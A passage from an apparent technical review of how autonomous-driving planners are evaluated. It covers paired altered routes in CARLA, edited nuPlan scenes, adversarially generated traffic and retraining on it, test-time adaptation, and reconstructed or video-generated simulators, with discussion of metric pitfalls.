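| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Expert (rules) | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

On the altered routes, the success rates of the seven learned planners fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop but still passed more altered routes than any other learned planner except TF++. Part of its high score on the source routes may come from familiarity with the location, since all the routes are in Town13, which was in the training data for its main version.

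A small drop from a low score is not evidence of robustness. TCP's Driving Score barely changed (24.7 to 24.5), but TCP had already failed 61% of the source routes, so its score had little room to fall. In the scenarios with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, UniAD's HM rose by 84%, from about 7 to 13, but UniAD still failed most of the time.

Drops in percentage points have the same weakness, because a planner that passes 36% of source routes can't lose more than 36 points. Counting the pairs in which a pass turned into a failure is more informative. Suppose two planners each pass 40 of 100 source routes and 32 of the 100 altered versions. One may have lost eight routes and gained none, while the other lost 25 and gained 17. The second planner is much more sensitive to the changes, but both have the same averages. These counts are also a better basis for error bars than the average pass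 rates.

Some pairs would have different outcomes even without an alteration, because CARLA is not fully deterministic. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with Driving Scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then diverged. Running each source route twice would show how many passes turn into failures by chance.

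Newer planners score higher on both kinds of route. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists success rates on unaltered and altered routes of 95.0% and 75.0% for BridgeDrive, 93.3% and 70.7% for TFv6, a successor to TF++, and 83.3% and 68.7% for BevAD. The best result on altered routes has risen by about 14 points since the original paper. The gaps between the two kinds of route, 15 to 23 points, are about as large as those of the stronger planners in the table.

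### Which changes caused failures

Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four planners with a source HM above 70 in more detail: PlanT 2.0, SimLingo, TF++ and HiP-AD. The next table gives their average HM for each category of change. The source scores were calculated from the altered scores and relative drops in the paper.

| What the altered route requires | Example | Source HM | Altered HM | Relative drop |
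|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new behaviour | Wait at a fully blocked road | 86 | 39 | 53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | Pass a car parked at an odd angle | 62 | 41 | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | Brake for an animal | 82 | 76 | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Drive past roadworks beside the road | 91 | 86 | 4.4% |

New behaviours caused by far the largest drop, but the planners were almost as bad at steering round unfamiliar obstacles (39 against 41). The drops differ mainly because some source routes are harder than others. Three of the four new-behaviour classes start from a route with no special situation, which the planners handle well. The steering classes start from a route with a standard obstacle, which already causes many failures.

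In the fully blocked scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales cover the whole road. The car must stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. Of the four planners, PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop in HM (69.5%) and TF++ had the smallest (26.7%). In one failure, TF++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

A more extreme version uses a wall, which carries a full-size picture of a road on four of the five routes and is plain brick on the other. The planners' HM fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo followed the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. The picture can't be the whole explanation, because the planners also failed at the brick wall, PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images, and the picture cannot hide the wall from TF++'s lidar.

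SimLingo also did badly when a small group of pedestrians walked along its lane. Its HM fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. It often slowed down, but its written output described a car or cyclist that did not exist. It had apparently learned to follow vehicles and could not apply that skill to pedestrians.

The hardest steering scenarios used obstacles built from objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo all had an HM below 12, and TF++ reached 22.8. Some of these obstacles were large and clearly visible to both cameras and lidar. Many came from the same graphics library as CARLA's standard obstacles, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores.

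The planners did much better when they only had to slow down or stop. HiP-AD and TF++ usually detected deer and zebras, which have long, upright legs like a pedestrian's, but often missed pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% when snow or stickers covered part of the sign. It still stopped, but too far from the line to satisfy CARLA's rule. That error is much less dangerous than missing the sign.

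Some planners also overreacted to irrelevant objects in ways that the small drop does not reflect. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly on these routes, and PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. A planner that overreacts like this can still pass, as long as it hits nothing and finishes in time.

The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, only about six per class, so the category averages are better evidence than the exact score for any one scenario.

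### Tracing a failure to its cause

A pair shows that a planner fails after a change, but not which part of the scene it relied on. Smaller edits can narrow this down. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's HM fell from 100 to 0. When they removed the sign, TF++'s HM fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. The researchers suggest that TF++ had memorised how the whole site appears in lidar data. This is possible, but TF++ and SimLingo differ in many other ways, and TF++ was already failing on most of the unaltered sites.

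The explanation for PlanT 2.0 is stronger because Gerstenecker and colleagues had tested it directly in their 2025 paper on the planner. They edited the planner's list of objects and observed its planned path. The planner swerved when they moved the roadworks off the right-hand side of its lane, as it did for roadworks in the opposite lane. When they deleted the cones but left the sign in its lane, it planned to drive straight into the sign. PlanT 2.0 had learned to change lanes when it detected cones, wherever they stood. This shortcut works on standard CARLA roadworks, where the cones mark an obstacle in the car's own lane.

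Perception cannot be the only cause of these failures. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, and it still lost more points than any planner that uses sensors.

At least some of the new objects must have reached PlanT 2.0's input, because it reacted to the mailbox. Others may not have, since its training data listed static objects only from construction sites. But the blocked roads also included trucks and vans, and vehicles have always been part of its input.

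The argument does not show that perception is good enough in the other planners. TF++ failed to detect one obstacle that was plainly visible in its lidar data. *AutoAgent0* gives a rough idea of how much perception still matters. The system checks a planner's trajectory against a separate set of detections. If it rejects the trajectory, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or going round the obstacle. With SparseDriveV2 as the planner, the system raised the average success rate over source and altered routes from 63.4% to 83.4%. Replacing its detections with the simulator's true object data raised the rate to 90.3%.

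Most of the improvement was on altered routes, where success rose from 52.5% to 85.0% on 80 pairs not used for calibration. Steering round unfamiliar obstacles remained the hardest category, because the system often avoided a collision but then found no safe way past.

The PlanT 2.0 experiments also revealed shortcuts unrelated to unfamiliar objects. PDM-Lite, the expert that produced the training data, begins to steer round an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the data a car that has already turned towards the oncoming lane has a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in four scenes with oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15°, the planned speed jumped from waiting to normal driving, although the traffic was still there. The planner was using the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear, just as the model in the earlier example used the brake light on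 the dashboard as a shortcut.

Another test moved the car towards a parked vehicle that was about to pull out. PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down at first, but once the gap fell below 6 m, it planned to drive at 36 km/h. In the training data, CARLA's parked cars always pull out before the gap gets that small, so the planner had never had to wait at such a short distance.

Gerstenecker and colleagues blame most of these faults on the training data, which contains few kinds of obstacle and nearly identical lane changes by the expert. The edited scenes were few and hand-picked, so they show what can trigger a failure but not how often failures would happen. *Fail2Drive* later confirmed the reaction to construction sites in closed-loop tests.

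### What an expert driver can and cannot prove

To check that the new scenarios were solvable, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite to handle them. The extended version passed 95.3% of the altered routes, so a driver with full information can solve nearly all of them.

This result does not show that rule-based planners generalise better than learned ones, because the researchers wrote the extra rules after choosing the scenarios. To test generalisation, they would have to run the original PDM-Lite. The result also does not show that a planner with one camera could have detected the obstacle in time, because the expert was given the true object positions.

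An expert's failure is even weaker evidence about whether a scenario can be solved. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine so that it stuck out 0.49 to 0.68 m into the lane, which always left at least 2.32 m of free space for a car 1.84 m wide. The *Fail2Drive* expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, so an expert check would have labelled the scenario unsolvable, but HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 runs.

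Bulat and colleagues instead decide from measurements whether a gap is passable. Their limit is 2.30 m, which allows for the mirrors and a small margin. They vary the gap in steps and record whether the planner attempts it and whether it gets through without contact. In one test, two parked cars leave a gap that ranges from 3.64 m to zero. TFv6 attempted the gap at least half the time down to a width of about 2.82 m, and stopped before every gap below the 2.30 m limit. BridgeDrive attempted every gap, including the closed one, and in some runs pushed a parked car up to 55 m.

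The Driving Score does not reliably penalise driving into obstacles. On the blocked gaps, SimLingo drove into the cars every time and averaged 52.2, while the three planners that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. SimLingo gained more from progress than it lost for the collisions. BridgeDrive scored only 36.1 for similar driving, so hitting an obstacle does not always raise the score. *Fail2Drive* reduces the problem by removing the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a planner that waits has a chance to finish.

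To reward stopping as well as driving on, Bulat and colleagues use decision accuracy:

DA = ½ × (share of passable gaps passed cleanly + share of blocked gaps where the car stops)

A planner that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that never stops but gets through every passable gap. Across three sets of scenarios, including left turns across oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60 and BridgeDrive only 0.26, although their Driving Scores were close (75.5 and 71.8). The expert scored 0.74. It lost points partly because it waited at only 13 of the 29 gaps in traffic that were too short by the researchers' rule. TFv6 waited at six of those gaps.

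Paired tests could use the same idea. The blocked-road scenario shows that planners fail to stop, but it has no matching narrow-gap scenario to identify planners that stop too readily.

### Edited scenes from real recordings

Before *Fail2Drive*, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, another closed-loop benchmark of this kind. It edits recorded nuPlan scenes and gives planners the true object positions. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types: roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers, two kinds of parked-car obstacle, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic.

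The researchers first looked for hard scenes in the existing recordings. They collected 51 in which PDM-Closed, the best rule-based planner, scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulation had started the car in an unsafe position or made an object appear suddenly. Another eight had unrealistic traffic, and 13 showed only basic faults such as getting stuck at a stop line. That left ten, so they built hard scenes themselves by adding cones, vehicles and pedestrians. The jaywalkers start to cross when the car approaches, so that the planner has a chance to react.

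PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan. The best learned planners scored 25 on interPlan. Nearly every planner scored zero at accident sites and when overtaking a parked car through the oncoming lane. A hybrid planner, in which a language model chose a manoeuvre and PDM-Closed carried it out, had the highest interPlan score, 53.

The score of 92 comes from a different set of scenes, so these figures are not a paired comparison. The overall score can also mislead. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and never reached the target lane in the lane-change scenes, but it still scored 62 on them because it drove safely and comfortably.

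Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, report much higher scores.

| Type of planner | Best in the 2024 paper | Best in *RAD-LAD* |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 42 (PDM-Closed) | 72 (RAD) |
| Learned | 25 (DTPP and PDM-Open) | 40 (LAD) |
| Hybrid | 53 (language model and PDM-Closed) | 74 (RAD-LAD) |

RAD extends PDM-Closed by adding lane changes, replanning the route at every step and relaxing some traffic rules when something blocks the way. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of interPlan's difficulty was geometric, and that PDM-Closed failed because it lacked basic manoeuvres. The 30-point improvement supports this. It is weaker evidence that RAD would handle other unusual scenes, because RAD's designers, like those of the *Fail2Drive* expert, knew which manoeuvres the benchmark required. RAD also beat PDM-Closed on ordinary nuPlan scenes, so the additions were useful beyond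 interPlan.

LAD, which combines a small language model with a learned planner, scored 40, still below PDM-Closed. Other recent learned planners scored lower, including Diffusion Planner with 25. Researchers continue to use interPlan, including Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *GRID-Planner*. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses interPlan's editing tools to build a separate set called InterPlan-LongTail.

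### Do failures in CARLA matter outside it?

CARLA's limited variety may have created some of the shortcuts that *Fail2Drive* exposed. Real roadworks come in many layouts, with and without cones, so a planner that changed lanes for every cone would often act differently from the human driver in its training data, and training would weaken the shortcut. The wall with a printed road is also unlikely to appear on a real street.

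Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness on real roads. This is too strong for planners in general. A planner trained on real images might fail in CARLA because the graphics are out-of-distribution for it, yet stop for a real hay bale. The argument works better for planners trained in CARLA, because the graphics are familiar to them and their source scores show that most of the stronger ones can drive there. If such a planner ignores a hay bale, it has not learned to avoid obstacles in general, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on a real road.

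It is less clear whether the training method is at fault or only the data. SimLingo had the second-largest drop even though it starts from a vision-language model pretrained on general images and text. More varied driving data may help. *Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilt real work zones from dashcam videos in 17 cities and tested planners that receive true object positions. These planners struggled too, and removing all the moving traffic improved their results only modestly, so most of the difficulty came from the layout. In one Chicago scene, Diffusion Planner steered into the coned-off area towards a parked truck. Adding training data from even one of the cities improved results across all 17.

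*Dash2Sim* shows that planners' trouble with roadworks is not limited to CARLA, but it does not show that planners trained on real data react to cones as PlanT 2.0 does. A tester could check this by moving or deleting the cones in the rebuilt work zones. In a second experiment, the tester could retrain PlanT 2.0 on CARLA data with many more kinds of obstacle and a less predictable expert, then run the same 100 pairs again. The narrow data would be the main cause if the gap nearly closed on objects that were still new to the planner, but the training method would be the more likely cause if the gap stayed large.

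## Searching for traffic that makes a planner fail, and retraining on it

The scenarios in *Fail2Drive* and interPlan contain only the difficulties that their designers thought of. Researchers can instead let an algorithm adjust the movements of other road users in recorded traffic until the planner fails. This can produce hundreds of failure scenes, which can then be added to the planner's training data. Both uses make results harder to interpret, because a failure rate partly reflects how hard the search made the scenes, and a retrained planner may have learned to handle only the kinds of difficulty that this search produces.

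### What the search optimises

The algorithm usually starts from a recorded scene and picks one road user as the attacker. It then changes the attacker's path in small steps to reduce a cost:

cost = danger term + w × realism term

The danger term falls as the attacker gets closer to hitting the ego vehicle. The realism term, weighted by w, rises as the attacker departs from recorded or typical driving. With the danger term alone, the search would often produce a car that turns sharply and rams the ego vehicle. The realism term penalizes such driving but does not rule it out, so most methods also need a rule that rejects crashes no planner could have avoided.

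STRIVE and KING, both from 2022, are early examples. STRIVE searches within a learned model of traffic, which keeps the scenarios it generates close to normal driving. It then runs a second optimisation to look for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe, and accepts the scenario only if it finds one. KING uses a simple model of how a car moves to calculate how a small change in steering or acceleration would affect the danger, then makes the changes that increase it.

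If the algorithm can move both vehicles at once, it may cancel its own attack. Its objective rewards the attacker for cutting in close and the ego vehicle for staying safe, and the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe is to move the attacker away. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, found that their method normally produced a valid scenario in 71% of attempts, but in 1% when the ego vehicle's safety conditions could also move the attacker.

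One method uses a language model to turn a description such as "the vehicle ahead brakes hard" into conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. Each condition specifies the one vehicle, called the attacker, that the algorithm may move to satisfy it. For a braking vehicle ahead, the attacker has to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, in a situation where the ego vehicle would hit the attacker if it drove on as before. Starting 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable, the ego vehicle has to stay behind the attacker and in its lane without touching anything.

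Each condition k has a robustness ρₖ, which is positive if the scene satisfies the condition, negative if it does not, and further from zero the larger the margin. If the condition is a gap of more than 0.5 m, a gap of 2 m gives a positive value and a gap of 0.2 m a negative one. Leaving out a scaling factor, the algorithm minimises this cost for each vehicle:

J = w × d + Σₖ λₖ × max(0, h − ρₖ)²

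Here d is the average squared change in the vehicle's position and speed from the original scene, and h is a margin of 0.1. The weight λₖ starts at 1 and quadruples after each round of optimisation that leaves condition k unmet. Once every condition holds with the margin h, the algorithm has only d left to reduce, so it tends towards the smallest change that produces the attack.

The algorithm moves the attacker first, while the ego vehicle keeps its original path. It then holds the attack fixed and searches for a response that starts only after the reaction delay. Zeng and colleagues also checked their scenarios with a simpler response, braking in lane without knowing what the attacker would do next. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from their main comparison and never required a deceleration above 2.0 m/s².

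The language model makes it easier to add new scenario types, but the conditions it drafts often fail. With these conditions, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 crash types from a US government list. For four of those 11, it produced only one. The planner tests below used four sets of conditions whose thresholds the researchers had set during development.

### How often planners failed

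Zeng and colleagues tested two learned, privileged planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 generated scenarios from nuScenes and 100 from CommonRoad, which includes recordings of American motorways. Each planner drove every scenario four times in closed loop, and a run failed if the planner caused a collision or left the road.

| Source | Planner | Original scenes | Generated scenes | Increase in points |
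|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 |

(The increases come from unrounded figures.) Almost all the extra failures were collisions with the attacking vehicle, which wasn't involved in any failure in the original scenes, so the attacks caused those collisions.

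The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. On nuScenes, cut-ins raised Diffusion Planner's failure rate by only 2 points. Pedestrians and cyclists crossing its path raised it by 20 points and turning vehicles by 50, but there were only 11 crossing scenarios and four turning ones. If the test had included more of these, the planner's average would probably have been much higher.

### How the severity setting changes the result

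In the default braking scenarios, the ego vehicle only has to be on course to hit the vehicle ahead eventually. The algorithm favors small changes, so it produces light braking that leads to a collision late in the scene. The ego vehicle can typically avoid the collision by slowing at just 0.5 m/s².

Zeng and colleagues then added a severity setting, *a*. Each scenario now requires the vehicle ahead to brake to a standstill, late or hard enough that the ego vehicle, once it can respond, has to brake harder than *a* to stop behind it with a safety gap. They made a similar change to the cut-ins. The next table compares scenarios built from the same source scenes at the default setting and with *a* at 4 m/s².

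| Scenarios | Planner | Failures, default | Failures, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 braking, nuScenes | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% |
| 64 braking, nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% |
| 82 braking, CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% |
| 82 braking, CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% |
| 62 cut-ins, nuScenes | Flow Planner | 9% | 58% |
| 62 cut-ins, nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% |

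The 13% and the 42% are both correct figures for the same Flow Planner, but neither means much without the setting that produced it. The setting also changes the gap between planners. On the nuScenes braking scenarios, Flow Planner is 5 points worse than Diffusion Planner at the default setting and 31 points worse at the severe one.

The severe scenarios left a clear margin for avoiding a collision. Half of the nuScenes braking scenarios required braking at about 2 m/s² or less, a third of the 6 m/s² used for hard braking in the earlier examples. (The figure is below 4 m/s² because avoiding contact takes less braking than stopping with the safety gap.) A 42% failure rate at that level is a real weakness in Flow Planner.

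Changing the generator can have as large an effect as changing the setting. Zeng and colleagues also tested the planners on scenarios from a hand-written cost function that moved the attacker further from its original path (a median of 23.7 m, compared with 9.4 m). Flow Planner failed on 46% of these. *World Models as Adversaries* compares several generators, including adapted versions of STRIVE and KING, and finds a similar trade-off. The KING-style attack disrupted the planner more than the STRIVE-style attack did, but its traffic was less realistic.

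If testers report a failure rate for each level of required braking, it is easier to compare planners tested with different generators, for example on scenarios that need 2 to 3 m/s². Braking is only part of the difficulty, though, since a cut-in may also be harder to notice than a car braking straight ahead.

### Carrying an attack into camera video

Testing a camera-based planner requires images of the attack, but rendering a video for every candidate path would take too long. *Challenger*, by Xu and colleagues, therefore searches using only positions and renders only the final result. A model trained on nuPlan trajectories proposes a batch of paths for the attacker, and a simulated controller checks how a real car would follow them. A scoring rule penalises leaving the road or hitting anything and rewards passing close to the ego vehicle's recorded path. The program keeps the better paths,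 makes small random changes to them and repeats. A video generator then renders the chosen attack for six cameras. One scene takes about 14 minutes on a server with four graphics processors, nearly half of it spent on rendering.

Two newer planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, collided less often under these attacks than VAD (7.05%) and UniAD (3.95%). SparseDrive's collision rate rose from 0.16% on re-rendered ordinary scenes to 1.03% under attack, and DiffusionDrive's rose from 0.16% to 1.67%.

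Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the search and measured the share of samples that were usable and in which UniAD failed. With the same 20 source scenes, this share was 6.17% for the full search, 3.49% without repeated refinement, and 0.13% with refinement but no scoring rule. UniAD was unchanged, so its apparent failure rate varied almost fiftyfold with the quality of the search.

They then kept only the scenarios in which one planner had failed and gave them to the other three, which failed in 45–85% of them. The planners may share weaknesses, but the rates could also have been high without the selection, because each scenario has about 39 samples and a collision in any one of them counts as a failure. Comparing these rates with the planners' failure rates on all the scenarios would settle this.

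*Challenger* is also an open-loop test, so a plan that ends in a collision counts as a failure even if the planner would have corrected it a moment later.

### Retraining on generated attacks

Zeng and colleagues also used their scenarios to retrain Diffusion Planner. They added the scenarios to its original training data, where they made up one ninth of the combined samples, and trained the planner to imitate the ego vehicle's response in each scenario. They then tested it on scenarios from different recordings or maps, some produced by the same generator and others by the hand-written cost function. They also tested it on the original versions of these scenes, without an attack.

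| Added training data | Failures, same generator | Failures, other generator | Failures, no attack | Change in distance covered, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% | (reference) |
| Original scenes | 40.5% | 57.7% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Generated scenes | 34.0% | 53.4% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Generated, 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 46.5% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |
| Generated, 1.5-second gap, severe braking | 24.2% | 43.1% | 1.8% | −4.2 points |

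Retraining on the default scenarios lowered the failure rate by only 2.8 points. The larger improvement came from changing the response the planner imitated so that it kept a 1.5-second gap to the vehicle ahead. Increasing the gap in the other generator's training scenarios had a similar effect. The planner therefore learned largely to follow at a greater distance. This made it slightly slower in ordinary traffic, but it also failed less often there, so the extra caution may have been worthwhile.

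The researchers chose test scenarios in which the original planner, or the version retrained without new scenes, had failed or had a close call. This makes the first row look worse than it should. The planner retrained on original scenes was not used to select scenarios, so the drop from 40.5% to 34.0% is a fairer estimate of what the attacks added.

All of this training and testing used cut-ins and braking vehicles on highways. The second generator helps check whether the planner had merely learned patterns specific to the first, but the results show improvement only on new examples of the kinds of scenario used in training.

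### Self-play against a traffic model

*World Models as Adversaries* (July 2026) tests a retrained planner on scenes that are less like its training data. It starts with Plan-R1, a learned planner for nuPlan, and a traffic model that predicts how other road users will move. The researchers first keep the planner fixed and train the traffic model to attack it with one or two vehicles at a time. To measure how much each attacker contributes, they rerun the scene with that vehicle driving normally and see how much better the planner does. They then keep the attackers fixed and retrain the planner, giving extra weight to the worse attacks and penalising any decline in its performance in normal traffic.

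The training scenes all came from nuPlan's training set. On InterPlan-LongTail, the researchers' own set of hard scenes, the planner's score rose from 34.9 to 40.7, but the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 45.9. On InterPlan10, a smaller version of interPlan, the planner's score rose from 41.0 to 45.9, passing PDM-Closed's 41.8. On the full interPlan, it rose by 2.1 points to 58.7, compared with 69.6 for PDM-Closed.

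These results are some evidence that the planner improved on new kinds of scenario, because it did not train on interPlan's edited scenes. It improved on seven of eight scenario types, most of all when driving straight in close traffic and when giving way in medium traffic. Those types are probably the most similar to the attacks it trained against.

The penalty for getting worse in normal traffic helped preserve the planner's ordinary driving performance. With it, the planner scored 80.1 on a hard nuPlan set and 90.7 on a random one with reactive traffic, compared with 77.5 and 90.0 for Plan-R1. Removing the penalty barely changed the hard score (80.2) but lowered the random score to 88.6. A test using only hard scenes would therefore have slightly favoured the planner that had become worse at ordinary driving.

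### Learning from the planner's own deviations

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the ego vehicle's path instead of the other traffic. They rotate, shorten or slightly disturb the plans of an existing camera-based planner and let the car follow the altered plans in HUGSIM, which scores the outcome. They discard runs that stray too far from the recorded path, where the images become unreliable.

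They use these runs to train two models and leave the original planner unchanged. The first model proposes corrections to the planner's trajectory, and the second estimates the long-term result of each corrected trajectory from its route progress, lane position, collisions and speed. While driving, the system generates 20 candidate trajectories and follows the one with the highest estimate.

The table gives HUGSIM driving scores before and after adaptation. LTF is a camera-only version of TransFuser.

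| Planner | 70 training scenes, Singapore | 70 new scenes, Boston | 10 scenes with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 → 66.4 | 22.2 → 60.9 | 4.5 → 70.4 |
| VAD | 31.9 → 67.0 | 29.3 → 61.2 | 16.0 → 74.7 |
| LTF | 46.7 → 60.0 | 41.9 → 57.0 | 24.2 → 56.3 |

The Boston scenes show that the method works in a city the added models were not trained on. The scenes with attackers are a new kind of scenario, because the training runs never changed how other vehicles behaved. In those scenes, UniAD covered an average of 11% of the route before adaptation and 95% afterwards. HUGSIM ends a run after a serious collision, so the adapted planner must have avoided one in most of the attacks.

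However, UniAD had covered only 39% of the route in ordinary Boston scenes. Its main problem was staying on course when its own plans controlled the car, and much of the improvement probably came from fixing that. Avoiding attackers also seems to have contributed. Removing the collision estimate made almost no difference in ordinary Boston scenes (60.8 against 60.9 in a version without the trajectory corrections), but Lin and colleagues report that it clearly reduced route completion when there were attackers. There were only ten scenes with attackers, so it is hard to estimate how much avoiding them contributed.

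### Adapting during the test

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, adapt a planner while it is in use, without any new labelled scenarios. Their base planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible trajectories and picks the best. Centaur samples 100 of these, sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. It divides each total by the sum of all five to get a share p, then calculates the planner's uncertainty:

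H = −Σ p × ln p

If all five directions have equal shares, H is 1.61. If one direction has 90% and the others 2.5% each, H is 0.46. Before planning each new frame, Centaur uses the previous four frames to make one small change to the planner's weights to reduce H. This can correct a single high-scoring trajectory in a direction where most others score badly, but it can also make the planner more certain of a wrong choice.

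Centaur raised Hydra-MDP's score on NAVSIM's standard test set from 90.3 to 92.6. On navsafe, a set of 229 difficult frames in ten categories, the reported score rose from 56.5 to 74.1. The category scores average 48.3 before and 72.0 after, which does not match the reported totals, but the gain is large by both measures.

Part of that gain probably comes from how Sima and colleagues chose the frames. They sorted the standard test clips by Hydra-MDP's own performance and looked through them for difficult situations. If a planner fails a random 100 of 1,000 scenes and a tester makes a benchmark from those 100, an equally good planner whose failures are unrelated would pass about 90 of them. Hydra-MDP beats TransFuser by 6.9 points on the full test set, but TransFuser scores higher in six of navsafe's ten categories.

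The result is also weak evidence about new kinds of scenario, because Hydra-MDP trained on NAVSIM's full training set, which may well include roundabouts, slip roads and bad weather. The categories are small, and not all scores improved. The roundabout score rose from 32.6 to 76.5 on seven frames, but the yielding score fell from 71.6 to 59.3 on 11 frames. Both tests are open-loop, so they do not show whether repeated updates would help or harm a longer drive.

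### A cleaner test of retraining

To find out whether a planner has learned something general, researchers should keep whole classes of scenario out of training. They could train on cut-ins and braking vehicles, then test on new cut-ins, pedestrians crossing, and cars turning across the planner's path. If failures fell from 40% to 20% on new cut-ins but only from 40% to 38% on crossing pedestrians, the planner would have learned mostly about cut-ins.

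The held-out class should differ from the training class in the response it requires as well as in the attacker. A longer following distance helps with both cut-ins and braking vehicles, so training on one and testing on the other would be a weak test of generalisation. A blocked lane, where the planner has to steer around the obstacle, would be a better test.

Researchers should choose the test scenes, severity setting and pass criteria before retraining begins. They should not select scenes because the original planner failed on them, since even an equally good planner would then appear to be an improvement. A control planner should get the same amount of extra training on unaltered scenes. After retraining, a new search against the updated planner can reveal weaknesses that the original test scenes miss, but researchers should report the failure rate from that search separately because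 the scenes are different.

The retrained planner should also drive the source scenes again, with its progress and hard braking recorded alongside its collisions, because a planner can avoid more collisions while making much less progress. In an extreme example, Sima and colleagues replaced Hydra-MDP's plan with a cautious one whenever its uncertainty was high. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2.

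A test set also becomes less reliable as researchers use it to make decisions. If a team tries 20 versions of a planner on 100 scenes, every version has a true failure rate of 20%, and their results vary independently, the best version will appear to fail only about 12–13% of the time, by luck alone. Zeng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the 1.5-second gap on separate validation scenes. Once a test set has guided such choices, researchers should treat it as development data and test the next claim of improvement on a new set. A generator can easily supply new instances of a known attack, but someone still has to think of new classes of attack.

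## Reconstructed and generated worlds, and how to validate them

Two newer kinds of simulator combine realistic images with closed-loop driving. One reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, and the other uses a video model to generate what the cameras would see. CARLA also lets a planner drive for itself, but with game-engine graphics, while an edited recording shows a real street that the planner cannot drive through. Both newer kinds can make a good planner fail or hide a bad planner's mistakes, so testers need evidence that the simulated results match real driving.

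### How the two methods work

Reconstructing a street requires recorded camera images and the camera's position for each one. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns the colour and density of every point in the scene. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a line from the camera into the scene and combines the colours along it. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs and projects them onto the image, which is much faster. Both methods adjust the scene until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Each vehicle usually has its own model, so a tester can delete or move it.

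Reconstruction works best near the recorded path. Farther away, the renderer has to draw surfaces that the cameras never saw, such as the far side of a parked van, and the images may contain blur, gaps or ghostly shapes. Pedestrians are also hard to reconstruct because their bodies change shape as they walk.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video generator trained on about 21,000 hours of driving video. A separate program, AlpaSim, tracks where everything is. At each step, it moves the car along the planner's trajectory and draws the lanes and road users as simple lines and boxes from the car's new viewpoint. OmniDreams turns this drawing into realistic video, guided by one real starting image, a text description of the weather and lighting, and the frames it has already produced. The planner then receives the new frames and plans again.

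A generator can show snow, or a view several metres from the recorded path, but it can also omit or invent objects. If a pedestrian is in AlpaSim's records but not in the video, a collision counts against a planner that could not have seen them. If a pedestrian is in the video but not in the records, the planner may brake unnecessarily. When NVIDIA's researchers painted an unusual object into the starting image without adding a box for it, the two inputs conflicted and the object often moved inconsistently. Such objects behaved more plausibly in another version trained with some of the boxes missing.

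Errors also build up over time. Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the statistical features of generated and real video, and lower is better. In 20-second OmniDreams runs, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists this kind of drift among the main weaknesses of current driving models.

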